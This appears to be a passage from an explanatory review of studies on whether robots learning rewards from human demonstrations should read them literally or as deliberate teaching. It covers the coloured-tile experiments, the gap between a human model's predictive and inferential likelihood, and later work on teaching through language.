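All three differences were significant (p < 0.01). People who were teaching took detours through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. They lost no points by doing this because steps carried no penalty, and the two groups won about the same number of points on the grid (p = 0.80). People might teach less when a longer demonstration takes effort, such as pushing a heavy robot arm.

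In a simpler experiment with 59 people, the reward was at one of three locations. For two of them, people who were teaching took the route that best distinguished the goal from the others more often than people who weren't (1.82 times out of 3, against 1.05). For the third location, the model of teaching predicted no difference between the groups, but the teachers swerved more on their way to it (p = 0.03). Ho and colleagues suggest that the teachers were trying to signal that they were heading straight for the goal. So people had at least one way of teaching that the model left out.

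The extra information also helped an algorithm that treated every demonstration as literal. Ho and colleagues ran standard inverse reinforcement learning on the coloured-tile demonstrations, and it came closer to the true reward with the teaching group's data.

### Testing both robots on the same demonstrations

Milli and Dragan used the coloured-tile data to compare a literal robot with a pedagogic one. They took their human models from a follow-up paper by Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. The literal human chooses each action by the Boltzmann formula, with its Q-value in the exponent. The pedagogic human does the same with a modified reward for each step:

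r′ = r + κ · (literal robot's new belief in the true reward − its old belief)

The teaching weight κ sets how much the person cares about the robot's belief. If κ is 10, a step that raises that belief from 0.2 to 0.4 earns a bonus of 2, which exactly offsets the penalty for stepping on a dangerous tile. If κ is 0, only the reward on the grid matters.

Each robot began by assigning equal probability to the eight reward functions and updated its belief after every step, using its own model of the person. Milli and Dragan measured how often the reward function it rated most probable was the true one. A robot that was right about two colours and wrong about the third got no credit. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

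When the demonstrations came from the simulated pedagogic human, the pedagogic robot was more accurate than the literal robot, as the ranking theorem predicts. When they came from real people, the literal robot was more accurate.

| Accuracy, from highest to lowest | People | Robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Teaching | Literal |
| 2 | Teaching | Pedagogic |
| 3 | Not teaching | Literal |
| 4 | Not teaching | Pedagogic |

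The difference between the top two pairs was not significant, so the test does not show that a literal robot is better for people who teach. The difference between the first pair and the last was significant. Milli and Dragan conclude that the robot should be literal whether or not the person is teaching. That is a reasonable choice for this task, since the pedagogic robot showed no sign of an advantage with teachers, the people it was designed for, and came last with everyone else.

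The result is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the pedagogic robot is a best response to the person it meets. The robot was a best response to the simulated teacher, so the real teachers must have behaved differently from the simulated one.

### Teachers who are sometimes literal

Milli and Dragan suspected that people in the teaching group were sometimes literal, so they checked which of the two models described each participant better. The literal model fit better for 89.7% of the people who were not teaching, but the pedagogic model fit better for only 70.0% of those who were.

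They then simulated a teaching group in which people followed the pedagogic model only 70% of the time. The pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. (The share of teachers who were really literal may be below 30%. The same comparison put about 10% of the non-teachers in the pedagogic class, so it presumably misclassifies some teachers too.)

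Their second version mixes the two models at every step:

P(action) = α · P_pedagogic(action) + (1 − α) · P_literal(action)

For the teaching group as a whole, the best value of α was 0.5. The best values for individuals varied widely and tended to fall into two clusters. When simulated people all had α = 0.5, the pedagogic robot was 97% accurate. When they had the individual values instead, its accuracy fell to 90%, and the literal robot was again unaffected.

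Even α = 0.01 or α = 0.99 described the teachers far better than either pure model. This may be due less to people's strategies than to the large penalty a pure model can receive for a surprising action. Suppose the literal model gives an action a probability of one in a million and the pedagogic model gives it 0.5. The action then lowers the literal model's log-likelihood by 13.8. Mixing in 1% of the pedagogic model shrinks that drop to 5.3, and lowers the log-likelihood of any other action by at most about 0.01. A few surprising actions, whatever their cause, are enough to make a slight mixture fit much better.

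The mixtures also explain only part of the result, because at 90% accuracy the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan infer that real teachers depart from the model in further ways nobody has identified, and that the literal robot is more robust to those departures. The unpredicted swerving in the simpler experiment shows what such a departure might look like.

*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), a later analysis of the same participants, also shows differences between individuals. It measures how much better a teaching model fits each person's moves than a purely literal model does. The teaching model has three extra parameters, so this improvement would average about 3 even for people who never teach. The non-teachers averaged 3.5 and the teachers 13.5, but the teachers' standard deviation was 8.8, so some of them must have looked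 much more literal than others.

### Why a better prediction can give a worse inference

Milli and Dragan found that the pedagogic robot did not become more accurate when they tried to fix it by using the mixture as its model of the person, even though the mixture describes real teachers much better.

They explain how this can happen by separating two measures of a human model. Predictive likelihood is the probability the model assigns to people's behaviour when the reward is known. Inferential likelihood is the probability a robot using the model assigns to the true reward after seeing the behaviour. A robot needs a model with high inferential likelihood, but researchers usually fit models to maximise predictive likelihood.

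Their proof that the two can disagree uses nine observations. There are two possible rewards and three possible behaviours, x1, x2 and x3.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Times observed when reward 1 is true | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Times observed when reward 2 is true | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability under reward 1, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Probability under reward 2, first model | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
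| Probability under reward 2, second model | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The predictive likelihood is (2/3)⁶ · (1/3)³ = 0.0033 for the first model and (2/3)⁴ · (1/3)⁵ = 0.0008 for the second, so the behaviour is four times as likely under the first.

For inference, only the three observations of x2 matter, because x1 and x3 each reveal the reward with certainty under both models. With even prior odds, the first model leaves the robot undecided after x2, and its inferential likelihood is (1/2)³ = 0.125. The second model gives reward 2 a probability of 2/3 after x2. It is right twice and wrong once, so its inferential likelihood is (1/3) · (2/3)² = 0.148. The model that predicts worse therefore infers better. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3. That would give 0.099 and reverse the conclusion, but x2 occurs only twice with reward 2, so the exponent should be 2 and the claim holds.)

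This example depends on the robot having the wrong prior. Reward 2 is true in six of the nine observations, but the robot starts with even odds. If it started with the correct odds of two to one, the first model would have an inferential likelihood of 0.148 and the second 0.128, so the first model, which predicts better, would also infer better.

Participants in the experiment demonstrated all eight rewards, so the robots' equal prior odds were correct and can't be the explanation. But two imperfect models can differ in this way even when the prior is correct. Suppose a person always steps left first, whatever the reward, and then takes the better of two routes 80% of the time. One model gives the first step a probability of 1 and each route a probability of 0.5. Another gives the first step a probability of 0.5 and the better route its correct probability of 0.8. The first model gives every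 demonstration a probability of 0.5, while the second gives 0.4 or 0.1, depending on the route. Yet a robot using the first model learns nothing about the reward, while a robot using the second gives the true reward a probability of 0.8 when the person takes the better route.

A mixture could improve in the same useless way, by accounting for habits unrelated to which colours are safe. Milli and Dragan mention fitting a model directly for inferential likelihood, but warn that this is much harder because the likelihood then includes a sum over all possible rewards.

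### How far the test generalises

The robot comparison rests on one task and about 30 teachers, who gave one demonstration for each reward. They believed they were teaching a person, and they never saw what the learner had understood. Someone who teaches a household robot for a month will see its mistakes and can adapt. Adapting might bring their teaching closer to the pedagogic model or lead them to a private convention that the model doesn't include.

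The test also covers only one pedagogic model. Ho and colleagues chose its parameters in 2018 to make the simulated paths resemble human ones, not to optimise inference. A different model of teaching, or the same one with other parameters, might have done better.

Those parameters raise a further doubt about what made the literal robot robust. In the 2018 paper, the simulated people who are only doing the task have a beta of 12.5, but the naive observer, which corresponds to the literal robot, assumes a beta of 1/3. Suppose a person steps onto an orange tile when an equally convenient white tile is available. With beta = 1/3, the step has a probability of 0.50 if orange is safe and 0.34 if it is dangerous, so the observer's belief that orange is safe rises from 0.5 to only 0.60. After five such steps it reaches 0.87, which is why looping helps in the model. An observer who assumed beta =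 12.5 would be practically certain that orange is safe after one step.

If the literal robot in Milli and Dragan's test used the lower value, some of its tolerance for odd behaviour may come from the assumption that people are very noisy rather than the assumption that they are literal. Assuming very noisy people is a cautious choice for any robot. A comparison that varied the assumed noise separately could settle this.

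### What human observers do

People who watch a demonstration, like the robots, can interpret it literally or pedagogically. In 2018, Ho and colleagues showed the 464 demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment to new participants, who judged whether each colour was safe. The researchers told some of these observers that the demonstrator knew about them and was trying to show them which colours were safe, and told the others nothing about the demonstrator's intentions.

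Demonstrations from the teaching group multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5. Telling observers that the demonstrator was teaching multiplied them by 1.14. For an observer who would otherwise be right 80% of the time, these effects would raise accuracy to about 86% and 82% respectively. The second effect is small and only just significant (p < 0.05), but it favours pedagogic interpretation.

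The ranking theorem suggests that observers should lose accuracy if they wrongly believe that a literal demonstrator is teaching. The experiment found no significant loss, but its estimate of how much the benefit differed between the two kinds of demonstration was too imprecise to rule one out. The instruction also raised observers' confidence by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale. Watching a real teacher raised confidence by 3.3 points but improved accuracy considerably more than the instruction did. So believing that someone is teaching seems to raise confidence more than the gain in accuracy justifies, which is a milder form of the pedagogic robot's problem.

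In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues also ran simulated observers on the human demonstrations and report that the results followed the same general pattern as the human judgements. This is hard to reconcile with the robot test, in which pedagogic interpretation didn't help. A difference in scoring may partly explain the discrepancy. Ho and colleagues averaged the probability that an observer gave to the right answer for each colour, which gives credit for partial knowledge, while Milli and Dragan counted a guess as correct only if it was right about all three colours.

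The same paper describes an observer that infers both the reward and whether the demonstrator intends to inform, instead of assuming a literal or pedagogic interpretation. The observer learned more from the teaching group and rated that group as more intentionally informative (both p < 0.001). A robot built this way could infer from a person's behaviour whether to expect teaching, but it would still need a good model of how people teach.

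### Later studies of teaching

Much of the work on teaching robots doesn't test whether a robot should interpret demonstrations literally. For example, *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compares guiding an arm by hand, using a joystick and using hand gestures. It measures whether the robot can replay the demonstration, how long teaching takes and how much work it is for the person. Such results can help a designer choose an interface.

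*Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) is closer to a suggestion at the end of Milli and Dragan's introduction, to help people teach better instead of making the robot more pedagogic. Its user study examines how people's teaching changes when the robot guides them, including whether they then choose better demonstrations for a new but similar task. If people can learn to teach a simple robot well, a designer may not need a detailed model of how they teach.

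The evidence on language supports pedagogic, or pragmatic, interpretation more strongly. *How to talk so AI will learn* adds a behavioural experiment to the mushroom-foraging task, in which a speaker gives either instructions or descriptions. A literal listener who hears "pick the spotted red one" can follow the instruction in the current patch, but picks at random in any patch without such a mushroom. A pragmatic listener infers that the speaker probably values spots or the colour red, and can use this in other patches. The model of the speaker predicted what people in the experiment said, and the pragmatic listener recovered their reward functions.

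To address Milli and Dragan's warning about misspecification, the listener can infer the speaker's horizon along with the reward. The model covers only nine instructions and thirty descriptions, so it leaves out most of what people might say to a robot.

In a cooperative teaching game, *Show or Tell?* found that language was more likely than demonstrations to convey nuanced information, but suffered more when teacher and learner perceived different things. A robot that interprets speech pragmatically may therefore need to check that the speaker sees the same objects as it does. If the speaker can't see the spotted red mushroom, the robot should not treat their failure to mention it as evidence that they don't want it.
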